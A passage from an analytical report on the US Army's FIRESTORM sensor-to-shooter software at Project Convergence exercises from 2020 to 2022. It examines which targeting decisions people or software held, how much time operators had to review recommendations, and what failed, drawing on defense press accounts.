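It is also possible that the planners chose the cannon. Before the demonstration, the Army told Janes that Prometheus would pass target information to this cannon, and named the shell it would fire. Murray's advance description of the test, in Lacdan (2020), *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, also ended with a howitzer taking the shot. He told another audience that a drone or a ground vehicle might fire instead, so the plan may have been somewhat flexible. FIRESTORM may well have calculated a recommendation on the day. But if everyone involved already expected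 the cannon, neither the recommendation nor its approval is much evidence of who would choose the weapon in an unplanned fight.

The evidence that FIRESTORM did the pairing is better for the second phase, when the same cannon fired at a rocket launcher 56 km away. Government Executive, Aviation Week and Fox News all connect FIRESTORM with that shot. In the Fox News account, operators at Lewis-McChord found the launcher, and a helicopter then used a small drone to scout it before the gun fired. People could have checked the identification using the drone's view, but none of the three outlets described anyone doing so.

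### Slew to cue

In the third phase, FIRESTORM worked with guns mounted on armoured trucks, which stood in for combat vehicles that the Army had not yet built. Each truck had a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that a soldier inside aims with a joystick while watching a screen. Because motors turned the gun, FIRESTORM could point it at a target by sending a signal. The Army calls this "slew to cue", meaning that the gun swings round, or slews, in response to a cue from another sensor.

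The software's part ended there, Coffman said in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*. "The human has to pull the trigger", he said, and the gunner decides whether to fire based on what is visible in the sights. When the reporter suggested that the software could also fire the gun, Coffman replied that this was "nowhere on the scope".

A gunner in this position has a better view of the target than an artillery crew, which fires at coordinates. The gunner can see that a supposed enemy vehicle is a friendly one and hold fire. Judging whether the software chose the right weapon is much harder, because the sights do not show whether a mortar or another vehicle would be a better choice. The software also influences what the gunner examines, because while the gun and its camera point at one object, the gunner may not be looking at a nearer threat elsewhere.

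Slew to cue helps clarify what FIRESTORM did for vehicles in 2020. At Yuma, FIRESTORM could physically turn the weapon, which went beyond the warnings Patel described in 2021, but it still left firing to the gunner.

A U.S. Army article appears to contradict Coffman. It credits the vehicle team with artificial intelligence that can "autonomously engage a target". In ordinary military usage, engaging a target includes firing at it, but the writer may have meant only finding and aiming at it. Coffman is the better source because the reporter had asked specifically about firing, and none of the journalists at the demonstrations described a gun firing without a soldier's action.

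Aircraft movement was more automated. Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who led the Army's helicopter and drone modernisation, told Defense News that an aircraft or vehicle could take in data and set its own route to engage a target without the pilot's involvement. In the first phase, a Gray Eagle drone flew itself in at 300 feet, far below its usual altitude, and hit an armoured command vehicle with a Hellfire missile. A recognition program called Dead Center had found the vehicle. C4ISRNET reported that a human oversaw the recommendations in every engagement that used artificial intelligence, but the accounts of this strike do not identify who approved it. In the last shot of the exercise, a soldier on the ground took control of a missile carried by a Gray Eagle and fired it.

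### Who held each decision

Coffman told Breaking Defense that once the system detected a possible enemy, "a human must confirm that those are enemy or a threat" before artillery or vehicle guns fired. That check matters most for artillery and other indirect fire, because the crew never sees the target and cannot catch a mistake at the last moment.

The table combines Coffman's rule with the journalists' accounts and uses the four decisions set out earlier.

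| Decision | Artillery | Vehicle-mounted gun |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: is it an enemy? | Software proposed the target, and a person had to confirm it | Software proposed the target, and a person had to confirm it. The gunner could also check through the sights |
| Attack: should someone attack it? | An operator or commander approved | The gunner made the final decision |
| Pairing: which weapon? | Software recommended a weapon, and operators approved it in C4ISRNET's account | FIRESTORM calculated which unit should engage. Accounts describe no separate human approval of that choice |
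| Firing: who pulls the trigger? | The gun crew fired on order | The gunner fired, after the software had aimed the gun in some cases |

Coffman's rule covers the first row but not the third, so the Army could truthfully say that a human was in the loop even if in practice the software decided every pairing.

Officials at a press briefing on 23 September described an arrangement of roughly that kind. According to AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, a human approved the targets, machine learning "then decided which weapon system" would attack them, and a human confirmed the weapon's release. C4ISRNET, however, reported that operators approved "the algorithm's choice" of the cannon. The two accounts may describe the same action, since an operator who confirms the release of a recommended weapon has, at least formally, also accepted the pairing.

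The accounts also conflict over who or what identified the target. According to Stars and Stripes, in a demonstration on 21 September, a satellite sensor spotted an object and FIRESTORM determined that it was an air defence weapon. FIRESTORM then ranked it as a target that the Army needed to destroy and recommended a howitzer. The newspaper reported that no human was involved until a commander decided to strike. C4ISRNET reported that Prometheus made the identification, and Government Executive reported that there was a human operator in Washington State between the satellite and Yuma.

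The journalists described different days, so the arrangements might have differed, but the newspaper probably used "FIRESTORM" to mean the whole chain. The Army had said publicly before the demonstrations that Prometheus would identify targets, and Nelson confirmed afterwards that Prometheus and the ground station had passed targets to the cannon.

*Stars and Stripes* may be closer to the truth about when a person first took part. The operator in Washington State might have studied the image or only forwarded what Prometheus produced. If the operator only forwarded it, the commander at Yuma received the target's identity, its priority and the recommended weapon together, and made three of the four decisions with one approval. This would still satisfy Coffman's rule, because a human had confirmed the target before the gun fired, but it would be a much weaker check than two people examining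 the evidence at different stages.

### What "recommends" and "tasks" imply

Coffman's remarks in Defense Daily and the U.S. Army's report from Yuma both describe FIRESTORM as recommending shooters and also tasking them. Who has the authority to pair targets with weapons depends on what "tasking" means.

Under one reading, "tasking" means only delivering an order that a person has already approved. The operator then has formal authority over the pairing, but their authority in practice depends on how well they review it.

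The verbs could also mean that the software sends a task straight to a crew, which then decides whether to fire. In that case the software has pairing authority, and the crew can only veto its own shot. If the crew declines, someone else or the software has to find another shooter. The veto is less useful to a mortar crew than to a gunner, because the mortar crew usually cannot see the target and has no independent reason to question the order.

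In Rugen's account of the drones' part in the network, reported in Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020), algorithms match threats to the best weapons and automatically load the targeting data into AFATDS, "when it works", as the reporter put it. AFATDS has points at which staff can intervene, so a mission could reach it automatically and still wait for a person. But the mission would already have a weapon attached, and the software's choice would stand unless staff stopped or changed it.

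For the long-range cannon, the first reading fits best. C4ISRNET's reporter saw recommendations appear on screens for operators to review and approve, and Major General George likewise said that the human operator says which weapon fires. The evidence is weaker for the third phase. Government Executive reported that FIRESTORM "generated recommendations" in the second phase but "tasked" vehicles in the third, and that it "issued orders" for mortars to suppress enemy vehicles. The reporter may have been varying the verbs, and the same passage later returns to "recommendations". If the difference was real, the software had more authority over nearby weapons than over the cannon. That would make some military sense, because close fighting leaves less time for approval, but "human in the loop" would then have described two quite different arrangements in one demonstration.

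### What failed

The Army missed two targets in front of its visitors on 23 September, according to C4ISRNET. A Gray Eagle was supposed to guide a glide bomb dropped by a second drone, but the network connection failed and the bomb missed. A shell from the long-range cannon also landed beside its target and did not explode. Roque (2020), who watched for Janes, reported "multiple misfires" and rising tension in the room as people began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. Government Executive's reporter saw on the video that several targets were still standing after the Army had fired at them.

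Murray said the misses didn't really matter, because the exercise was about seeing, deciding and acting first, and those elements had "worked perfectly". Coffman also said the Army had not come for a precision fires exercise. Their argument is partly fair, since neither a hit nor a shell that fails to explode shows whether a howitzer was the right weapon.

The dud does, however, expose a problem with the information behind the pairing. Test officers explained in Schauer (2020), *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army*, that the XM1113 shell had flown many times with an inert filling but had never been fired with high explosive before Yuma. The Army knew something about where the shell would land but had no record of how reliably it would explode. If FIRESTORM used a probability that the shell would destroy its target, that number had to be partly an assumption, and an operator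 who approved the recommendation had no better information.

When a link is lost, weapons that rely on the same network can fail together, although the standard pairing formula assumes they fail independently. A lost link also stops the attack if a weapon needs a person's approval before it fires, but if the weapon can proceed unless a person intervenes, that person can no longer stop it. The Army's description of Yuma matches the approval arrangement, which is safer. A system that relied only on a person's ability to intervene would need a much more dependable network.

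Coffman said the network that the team built for the exercise was "not going to be sufficient to scale", meaning that it could not support a larger force. It was based on a design for a single brigade but had to work over much longer distances with limited capacity. Murray told C4ISRNET that ground units could talk to one another, as could aircraft, but that connecting the two groups was hard. A chain of small drones eventually relayed the signals, although crosswinds kept aircraft on the ground on many days.

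Army planners had expected operators to read information from one system and type it into another, but in several cases programmers managed to connect the systems directly. This saved time and avoided typing errors, but it also removed a step at which a person might have noticed that something about a target looked wrong.

The problem most relevant to Coffman's rule was in the recognition software. Coffman called aided target recognition, the software that labels likely targets in sensor data, "brittle", and said it needed more training data and had to work from moving vehicles on rough ground. The Army had prepared for the exercise with more than 3.5 million images of friendly and opposing vehicles. McCarthy compared the demonstration to the fourth repetition of an exercise and told reporters to come back when there had been 400. While the software was this brittle, human confirmation was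 a necessary safeguard. The officials gave no figures for how often the software mislabelled an object or how often a person caught the mistake.

### How far a rehearsed demonstration can show human control

The demonstration followed many months of planning and six weeks of work on the range. Programmers sat beside operators, "iterating and iterating until we got what we wanted", Coffman said in Schauer (2020), *The most important thing the Army is doing*. Murray told Government Executive that the Army had started with much more technology than it showed and chosen what was ready. This was a reasonable way to develop a prototype, but it also means the visitors saw a selection of sequences that the team had already made work.

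The targets were mock-ups of enemy tanks and air defences on an Army range. An operator who knows that the range contains only these mock-ups has little reason to doubt that an object is hostile. A harder test of target confirmation would include civilian trucks, friendly vehicles and decoys, and the operators would not know how many of each to expect. The journalists at Yuma reported no such test.

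The pairing problem may have been easy too. According to Lacdan, the Army planned to demonstrate each sequence with two sensors, two shooters and two targets. If both shooters fire, there are only four possible assignments, as in the earlier two-weapon example, and an experienced artillery officer could compare them without software. More targets appeared during the day, but a series of small problems is much easier than one large one. Good recommendations and quick approvals under these conditions would not show that the software could handle a crowded battlefield or that a person could supervise it there.

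The audience may also have influenced the operators. Koester (2020), *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*, reports that more than 100 senior Army leaders attended over the two days. Rejecting a recommendation in front of them would have interrupted a sequence that hundreds of people had spent weeks preparing. None of the accounts suggests that anyone told the operators to approve every recommendation, but the setting gave them little encouragement to reject one.

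An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2020) warned that Project Convergence could repeat habits that had damaged earlier military experiments, including fearing failure and distorting results to fit what leaders wanted. The Army avoided the worst of this by inviting reporters to watch live shots that could go wrong. Government Executive contrasted this openness with the Air Force's approach, which was mostly to tell journalists about its successes afterwards. The reports of missed targets are among the more reliable evidence from Yuma, because the Army had no interest in inventing them and independent witnesses saw the misses. Human review was much harder to witness, because a reporter could see an operator click but not what the operator had considered. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, wrote only that the satellite experiment had "reportedly" taken place.

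The Army does not appear to have published a count of the recommendations that operators received, changed or rejected in 2020. Aviation Week reported that the Army expected to produce results and recommendations by early 2021, but the later public accounts by Murray, Hagner and Patel contain no such figure. Patel's remark that the team lacked "quantified data" was about the benefit of better pairing, so someone may still have kept a log of approvals. At a later Center for Strategic and International Studies event, an Army speaker recalled that the 2020 exercise had really had one use case, shortening the time between seeing a target and putting rounds on it.

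At Yuma, Army test officers tracked the new artillery shell with five radars instead of the usual one because they had never collected data on the explosive version. The operators' decisions were just as new, and a simple log could have recorded each recommendation, the alternatives on the screen and what the operator did. Without such a log, later exercises have no 2020 rejection rate for comparison, and it would be very hard to detect a change in how readily people accepted FIRESTORM's choices.

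## How long the process took, and how long people had to approve

The time an operator has to examine a recommendation limits how much they can check. The Army does not appear to have published how long operators at Yuma spent approving FIRESTORM's choices, and the journalists who watched them did not report a time either. Officials did give times for longer parts of the process, which put a rough upper limit on how long approval can have taken. But officials and reporters measured from different start and end points, so the figures are not directly comparable.

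### The published figures

General Murray gave the earliest figure in September 2020, before the demonstrations for visitors. Lacdan reported it as a goal of less than 20 seconds from seeing a target to hitting it. At about the same time, Breaking Defense quoted Murray as saying that the Army already had "some success" at that speed.

Officials at the event made the better-known claim, that the process had gone from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* defines it most clearly. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reported that a satellite-to-cannon engagement on 21 September took under a minute. Defense One's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* reported that the time fell from 15 minutes to less than one. Roque, in *Lessons learned*, wrote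 that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal on 23 September, although the chain of events was hard to follow. Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, gave the latest figure at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event after the 2021 exercise.

| Figure | Who gave it | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds, as a goal | Murray, in Lacdan | 10 September 2020 | Army sees the target | Army hits the target |
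| Under 20 seconds, with "some success" | Murray, in Breaking Defense | September 2020, before the demonstrations | Satellite detects the target | Shots fired |
| Under 1 minute | Reporter, Stars and Stripes | 21 September 2020 | Satellite spots an object | Cannon fires |
| 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Army officials, in C4ISRNET | September 2020 | Sensor data collected | Weapon ordered to engage |
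| 20 minutes to 20 seconds, as a goal | Roque | 23 September 2020 | "Decision-making cycle", undefined | Undefined |
| About 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Aviation Week | 2020 | "Decision cycle", undefined | Undefined |
| As much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases" | Senior developers, in Fox News | September 2020 | "Sensor" | "Shooter" |
| 15 minutes to under 1 minute | Reporter, Defense One | September 2020 | Sensor picks up the target | Weapon hits it |
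| Under 20 seconds, "supposedly" | Congressional Research Service | September 2021 | Satellites and drones sense the target | Weapon engages it |
| Almost 20 minutes to 32 seconds | AFCEA | 2021 | Data relay in one passage, "decision-making time" in another | Undefined |
| 10 to 20 minutes, to under 30 seconds | Murray and Hagner | October 2021 | Target identified | Engagement |
| 14 minutes on average, to "seconds" | Richardson, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies | After the 2021 exercise | Soldier sees the target | Rounds on target |

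General Joseph Martin, the Army's second-ranking officer, also told *Stars and Stripes* that he hoped a future system could call on Navy destroyers and Marine Corps jets and attack in under 30 seconds. The table leaves out this figure because it was a hope for a future system.

### What each clock measured

C4ISRNET's 20-second figure covers the time until the weapon receives its order. Operators approved a recommendation before the order went out, so the figure should include their approval, but it excludes the gun crew's work and the shell's flight.

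Murray's total runs until the shots are fired, so it includes the gun crew's time. In the training data that Proctor published in 2016, the Army's standard for a gun crew was 30 seconds with a light howitzer and a minute with a heavier one. A crew that took the full 30 seconds would by itself exceed Murray's total. The crew could have beaten the standard if the gun was already loaded and pointing roughly the right way, which is easy to arrange in a rehearsed demonstration. A drone or a ground vehicle, which Murray named as alternatives, could also fire sooner than a howitzer.

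Three of the figures measure the time until the target is hit. Richardson's "seconds" is too vague to check against a shell's flight time, but the other two are too short to apply to the long cannon shots. A shell would have to average 2,000 metres a second to cover 40 km in 20 seconds, and howitzer shells leave the barrel at roughly half that speed or less. Even Defense One's figure of under a minute would require an average of more than 930 metres a second for the 56 km shot, and the shell climbs steeply and slows as it flies. The reporter may have meant the vehicle guns, or may have used "hit" to mean "shoot at".

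The order for the 40 km shot went out in less time than the shell then spent in flight, a comparison that did not depend on an official's timing. Assuming the shell averaged 500 metres a second, it flew for 80 seconds, so the comparison is as consistent with a 70-second process as with a 20-second one.

AFCEA's 32 seconds is the hardest figure to interpret. The article first describes it as the time FIRESTORM took to relay data back to soldiers, then as the new "decision-making time". Neither phrase appears in a quotation from Patel. If the 32 seconds covers only the relay of data, the person decided afterwards and could have taken much longer. If it also covers the decision, the person had less than 32 seconds. The figure also conflicts slightly with what Murray and Hagner wrote a few months later, that FIRESTORM had completed the mission at Yuma in less than 30 seconds. The two numbers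 could come from different runs, or Murray and Hagner may have rounded.

The Congressional Research Service probably had no measurement of its own. Its summary lists the same possible shooters that Murray had named in advance, and its diagram of the exercise comes from an Army briefing dated 10 September 2020, before the demonstrations. "Supposedly" is a fair word, because the Army had announced the result as a goal and no outside body had timed it.

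Most of the 20-second claims also describe favorable cases. Officials told C4ISRNET that the time depended on network quality and on the number of hops the data made between sensor and destination. The developers quoted by Fox News claimed 20 seconds only "in some cases". None of the sources gives an average time, a slowest time, or the number of engagements the Army timed.

### How much faster than before

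Richardson's 14 minutes is the most useful baseline because it is an average with a stated start and end. It runs from when a soldier at the National Training Center sees the opposing force to when rounds land on it. It fits reasonably well with Proctor's averages of 11 to 13 minutes in Louisiana, which cover a shorter span, from the request reaching brigade headquarters to the first round being fired. Twenty minutes is the slow end of Murray and Hagner's range, and comparing it with the fastest new missions makes the process look 60 times faster.

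A fairer comparison would end both measurements at the same point. Assuming a crew needs 60 seconds to fire after the order and the shell flies for 90 seconds, adding C4ISRNET's 20 seconds gives 170 seconds from sensor data to impact. That is about five times faster than the 14-minute average, whereas dividing 14 minutes by 20 seconds gives a factor of 42. A fivefold improvement would still matter a great deal to a crew trying to hit a launcher before it moves.

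Some of that improvement may have come from the test conditions. In Proctor's data, the brigade's step took more than eight minutes, mostly to clear the ground and the air. If the Army had cleared the Yuma range beforehand, FIRESTORM's missions skipped the slowest part of the older process and would have been faster with any software.

Better communications can also save many minutes without a new way of choosing weapons. Nemec and Caldwell wrote that AFATDS could already process a digital request "instantly" at each level of command, but only while the links stayed up. Buckner, Cuff and colleagues report in *Innovation and Experimentation* that when the links failed at the National Training Center, battalions called in their missions by voice, which clogged the radio net, and the brigade's staff typed each one into AFATDS by hand. The missions that piled up took more than 30 minutes, and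 crews never completed some of them. In a 2024 rotation, a brigade put commercial satellite terminals at its main artillery posts, so operators could send missions with clicks instead of reading commands back over the radio. Buckner and colleagues report that the brigade fired a record number of missions, and credit the satellite links.

FIRESTORM's gain over the older process therefore came from at least quicker pairing, better links and less retyping, and perhaps also from a range that needed no clearing. The Army has not published how much each contributed. Quicker pairing is unlikely to account for many of the minutes saved, because AFATDS already recommended weapons.

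### How much time was left for approval

If a person's approval falls inside a timed total, that person had only the time the machines did not use. In symbols,

R < T − M − N

where R is the time people had for review, T is the upper limit on the whole process, M is the time the software took to compute, and N is the time the data and orders spent crossing the network. With T at 20 seconds, review took less than 20 seconds minus M and N.

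The Army has not published M or N for Yuma, so the following values are assumptions chosen only to show the arithmetic:

- 4 seconds for software to process the satellite image and label a target
- 3 seconds for the message to travel from Washington State to Yuma
- 1 second for FIRESTORM to choose a weapon
- 2 seconds for the order to reach the gun

These steps take 10 seconds, which leaves less than 10 seconds for everything people did. In the satellite engagement of 23 September, that included the work of the ground station operator in Washington State. If that operator took 4 seconds, the person approving the shot had less than 6. A few clicks might use 2 of those, leaving less than 4 seconds to notice the recommendation, look at the target and decide. The soldier who had to add digits to the grid reference would have used more of the same total without reviewing anything.

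The other published totals give different limits. With the same assumed 10 seconds for machines and network, AFCEA's 32 seconds would leave 22 for people to decide, if that figure includes the decision. The one-minute engagement in Stars and Stripes ends when the cannon fires, so it also includes the gun crew's work. Allowing 30 seconds for that, as well as the 10 for machines and network, would leave less than 20 for the decision.

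The network delay could also be much longer than the example assumes. The U.S. Army's *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* describes another test, in which an Air Force control centre sent a request for fire to Army artillery at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and the machine-to-machine transfer alone took minutes. With a link that slow, a unit either misses a 20-second goal or has no time for review. Even a much shorter delay would reduce the time for review. If the message from Washington State took 8 seconds instead of 3, the approver would have 1 second instead of 6.

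This reasoning gives an upper limit only for the fast cases. If 20 seconds was the best result of many, a typical operator may have had considerably longer. The limit also doesn't hold if the thinking happened before the timing began. A commander might have watched a launcher on live video for several minutes, or decided that morning to attack every air defence launcher in a particular valley. The final click would then be quick because the commander had already made the judgement. In the second case, though, somebody would still have to check within the 20 seconds whether the object on the screen was a launcher.

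### How workload limits review time

Even without a deadline, a reviewer's time is finite. Suppose k people review recommendations that arrive at a rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) an hour, and one person reviews each. Together the reviewers have 3,600k seconds in an hour, so their average review cannot last longer than

3,600k / λ seconds

without an ever-growing backlog. One reviewer who receives 240 recommendations an hour has at most 15 seconds for each.

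| Recommendations an hour | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 240 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 150 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 36 seconds |

These rates are illustrative, because the Army has not said how many recommendations FIRESTORM made in an hour. The limits are also generous, because they assume that reviewers never rest, talk to anyone or do another job. If two people must check each recommendation, one confirming the target and the other approving the weapon, the same staff has half as long for each check.

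Recommendations are also unlikely to arrive at even intervals, and a queue forms when several arrive close together. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average time from a recommendation's arrival to the reviewer's decision is 3,600 / (μ − λ) seconds, where μ (mu) is the number of reviews one person can complete in an hour and λ (lambda) is the number of recommendations that arrive in an hour. A reviewer who averages 10 seconds per review can complete 360 an hour. If 240 recommendations arrive in an hour, the average wait for a decision is 3,600 / 120, or 30 seconds, including the review itself. To cut that wait to 10 seconds, the reviewer would have to average 6 seconds per review. A unit that wants both quick decisions and thorough checks therefore needs extra reviewers, who will be idle for part of the hour.

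At Yuma, the 20-second goal would probably have limited the operators well before their workload did. C4ISRNET counted ten operators running the demonstration, though not all of them were necessarily approving shots, and the Army fired at a modest number of targets over several hours. On a crowded battlefield, workload could become the tighter limit, especially as software gets better at finding targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that could increase the flow of choices people have to consider.

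### Whether faster machines leave people more time to think

AFCEA describes FIRESTORM as saving commanders "precious time for making decisions". On this view, faster data handling helps human review. Suppose data handling took 10 minutes and the commander's decision took 30 seconds. If software cuts data handling to 30 seconds, the commander can spend two minutes deciding, and the whole process still falls from ten and a half minutes to two and a half.

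The history of the older process gives this argument some support. Buckner and colleagues and Proctor describe minutes lost to failed links, retyping and telephone calls. A staff officer waiting for a radio channel is not using the time to study the target, so cutting the total time 60-fold need not cut the time spent thinking by as much. But the delays had some accidental benefits. Reading a message back catches errors, and while a target sits in a queue for five minutes, somebody might notice that it is a friendly truck.

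The Army's stated goals point towards using the saved time to shoot sooner, rather than to give people longer to decide. Murray's 20-second goal covered the entire sequence, so the demonstration would have missed it if an operator had taken an extra minute to look at the target. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the aim for artificial intelligence in its newer command software as "human decisions at machine speed". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting may become too fast for people to authenticate.

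In Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024), Alex Miller, by then an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, said that data reached weapons crews about a hundred times faster than at the first Project Convergence. One reason, he said, was that soldiers had stopped over-classifying information and could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person. That person was probably checking whether the information could be released, not whether to attack, so the change did not necessarily shorten anyone's review of a target. Miller's figure must also describe a narrower task than the 2020 claims do, because a hundredth of 20 seconds is a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to approve anything.

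An enemy's speed limits how long a commander can wait, but that limit may be longer than 20 seconds. Defense One reported that some Russian artillery crews could target Ukrainian positions within three minutes of spotting them. A unit that needed 10 seconds for its machines and network and 60 seconds for its gun crew could spend 110 seconds on review and still match that time. Some targets would escape during the review, and a commander under fire might reasonably accept a shorter one.

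Logs from the exercises could show how the saved time was used. Gary Lambert, who led data collection for the 2021 event, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that analysts had considered, for each measure, whether to use system logs or a person watching the soldiers. The results went into a repository that analysts from all the services can search, partly to compare one year with the next. Records of approval times from 2021 may therefore exist, but the Army does not appear to have published any.

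The most useful log would record when a target first appeared on the operator's screen, when the recommendation appeared, and when the operator approved or rejected it. A three-second approval is hard to interpret without knowing whether the operator had just seen the target or had been watching it for five minutes. A low rejection rate could mean only that the software was good, so analysts would have to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong and whether operators had rejected those more often than the sound ones. If approval times held steady or grew while the total time fell, and operators still caught the bad recommendations, faster data handling would have preserved or improved human review. If approval times fell along with the total and operators approved bad recommendations as readily as good ones, some of the Army's added speed would have come from less checking.

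The log would also have to include what was on the screen, because an operator who sees only a symbol on a map and the word "launcher" cannot do much more to confirm the target in a minute than in five seconds. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the 2021 event, said that on some days position reports from vehicles and units had taken up 96 per cent of the network's capacity. He wanted to keep capacity free for the pictures that commanders use when deciding on lethal force, but he expected that in the next war they would have to decide from "small amounts of data" instead of the full-motion video they had in the last one.

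## Later trials and successor systems, 2021 to 2026

A crowded network was one of several reasons a person approving an attack in the 2021 exercise might have had poor or misleading information. More is known about such problems in 2021 than in 2020 because the Army measured more. Officials who presented the results at the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that more than 300 analysts and data collectors studied about 110 technologies in seven scenarios over seven weeks. The Congressional Research Service counted 900 people collecting data, probably using a broader definition.

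Scientists had done much of the work in 2020. In 2021 the operators were mainly soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Bragg and from Joint Base Lewis-McChord, according to Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army ‘struggling’ to see joint battlefield* (2021). But the Army held no live demonstrations on that year's media day, so reporters could not check the official account against what they saw, as they had at Yuma in 2020.

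A board of 19 three-star officers from five services took about six months to agree on five questions, which the analysts broke down into measures. The questions covered useful technologies, ways through an enemy's long-range defences, bandwidth, performance on a poor network, and how artificial intelligence and shared data standards help "decision speed" and manoeuvre. None covered how well people check software's proposals, though the analysts may still have recorded approvals and rejections under one of their hundred or so more detailed headings.

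Gary Lambert's research centre reported directly to Lieutenant General Richardson. Lambert said this kept it free from "proponency", the interests of whoever is promoting a technology. That arrangement protects analysts from the laboratories but not from the command that ran the exercise. Colonel Magsig said commanders had received the insights at secret and top-secret level, so the public has only the general findings.

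### What operators could rely on in 2021

The planners had expected a shared map of friendly and enemy forces to be the easy part. General Murray told Breaking Defense that it "turned out the hardest one". He said a commander who wanted the whole picture would have needed four screens, one for each service's system. Connecting the maps took three weeks, and Magsig estimated that they were about 95 per cent integrated at the end.

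Some graphics flipped or inverted when passed between services. Magsig gave the example of a green box on a Navy map that became a red box on the Army's. He did not say what the box stood for, but in standard US military symbols red means hostile and green means neutral. An operator who checked a target against such a map could have become more confident in a mistake. Extra time would have helped only if the operator could also open an image from the sensor, and images competed for bandwidth with a large volume of position reports.

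The services' equipment used 24 or 28 message formats, by Magsig's count, and none of them could report that a target had already been destroyed. Magsig warned that without such a format an algorithm "could also be your own enemy", using up ammunition on wrecks. In the earlier example with two weapons, suppose target 1, worth 10, is already a wreck but the software still lists it as live, and target 2 is worth 2. The software will recommend firing both weapons at target 1. Target 2 then survives with its full value of 2, whereas firing both weapons at it would have cut the expected surviving value to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The person approving those shots would see two strong weapons and an important target, and would have little reason to object. The participants drafted a new format and proposed it to the Joint Staff.

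Target positions also went out of date. Lambert said that a track, the running estimate of a target's position, got worse when a satellite lost its lock, and that the exercise had relied heavily on sensors in space and in the air. A correct recommendation could therefore become wrong before someone approved it.

The recognition software misclassified some targets. Lambert said soldiers asked why and adjusted the algorithms in the field between runs. People evidently caught some of the errors, but the officials did not say how many there were or how many went undetected.

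In a reconnaissance scenario, soldiers told a group of ground robots what kinds of target to look for and then let them search on their own. Richardson said that algorithms on the robots recognised the enemy, worked out "the best shooter" and passed the information back. If so, software was proposing pairings before any person had seen the target. Richardson did not say who approved the pairings or which program chose the shooter.

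The software may have had few shooters to choose from. Breaking Defense reported 27 links between 15 types of sensor and 19 shooters, up from six links in 2020. Connecting every type of sensor to every shooter would have taken 285 links, so the exercise tried fewer than a tenth of them, and each type of sensor was linked to about two shooters on average. Unless a command post could pass targets to other weapons, the software often had only one or two shooters to compare.

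Pairing across services also raised the question of which service should engage a target. Colonel Andre' Abadie, who helped lead the planning, told Breaking Defense that the Navy knows it should shoot down a missile over water and the Army perhaps knows it should do so over land, but that an island might be confusing. Software could work out which launcher had the better chance, but somebody would still have to decide whether the software may assign a Navy weapon to a target that the Army considers its own. In such cases, authority over pairing is divided between the services as well as between people and software.

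### FIRESTORM's part in the 2021 exercise

None of these findings is specifically about FIRESTORM. Neither the officials at the Center for Strategic and International Studies nor Breaking Defense's report named it. It was probably present, since Ketula Patel had said beforehand that soldiers would use it for the first time at the exercise. The National Interest's *The Army Has Perfected New War Tactics During Its ‘Campaign of Learning’* connects it with the exercise and credits it with finding the best pairing "in a matter of seconds". This is weak evidence because the article doesn't say when those seconds start or end, and it compares them with the same 20 minutes that officials had cited in 2020.

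Recognition software misclassified the targets, and in 2020 other programs had handled recognition for FIRESTORM. The missing message about destroyed targets would have affected any program that assigned weapons, including FIRESTORM if it was in use. It remains unknown how good FIRESTORM's recommendations were in either year, or how soldiers treated them.

### Allies as the deciders in 2022

The next exercise involved about 3,000 people at Camp Pendleton, California, in October 2022 and about 4,000 at Fort Irwin in November, who tested some 300 technologies. FIRESTORM's role in it is documented only briefly. *Project Convergence 2022* (Lacdan, 2022) describes one Australian experiment in which US sensors detected an adversary and participants sent the information through FIRESTORM to Australian forces, who could then decide whether to attack.

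In that account, the attack decision clearly belongs to people in a different army from the one that owned the sensor and the software. It is less clear whether people or software chose the pairing. Lacdan calls FIRESTORM a network that "pairs sensors with shooters", so the software may have selected the Australians as the best shooter and left them free to refuse. Or planners may have already decided that the Australians would receive the target, and FIRESTORM only carried the message. Lacdan does not report what the Australians could see of the target, how long they took or whether they ever declined. If they received only a position and a label, they would have had to trust an American identification that they could not check.

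The British Army's *Project Convergence 22* describes the army's own procedure. Soldiers or a drone find a target, a "decider" in a headquarters judges what to do about it, and a weapon such as a rocket launcher attacks. Troops under fire have delegated authority to use an anti-tank missile without asking. When there is more time, the decider might leave an isolated tank alone to see where it goes, or deal first with four targets a kilometre away that pose a greater threat. The standard pairing formula can prioritise the more threatening targets by giving them higher values, but it cannot represent the benefit of leaving a tank alone to watch it, because it treats every surviving target as a loss.

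In one British experiment, automation and sensors on an F-35 fighter were to communicate directly with a rocket launcher, which would strike "without the need for HQ". The pilot might still choose whether to send the target, and the launcher's crew might still choose whether to fire. But a rocket crew cannot see what it is shooting at, and a pilot has less time and less information about the wider battle than a headquarters does. The British Army described the experiment while the exercise was under way, gave no result, and did not connect it with FIRESTORM.

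### Where FIRESTORM's trail ends

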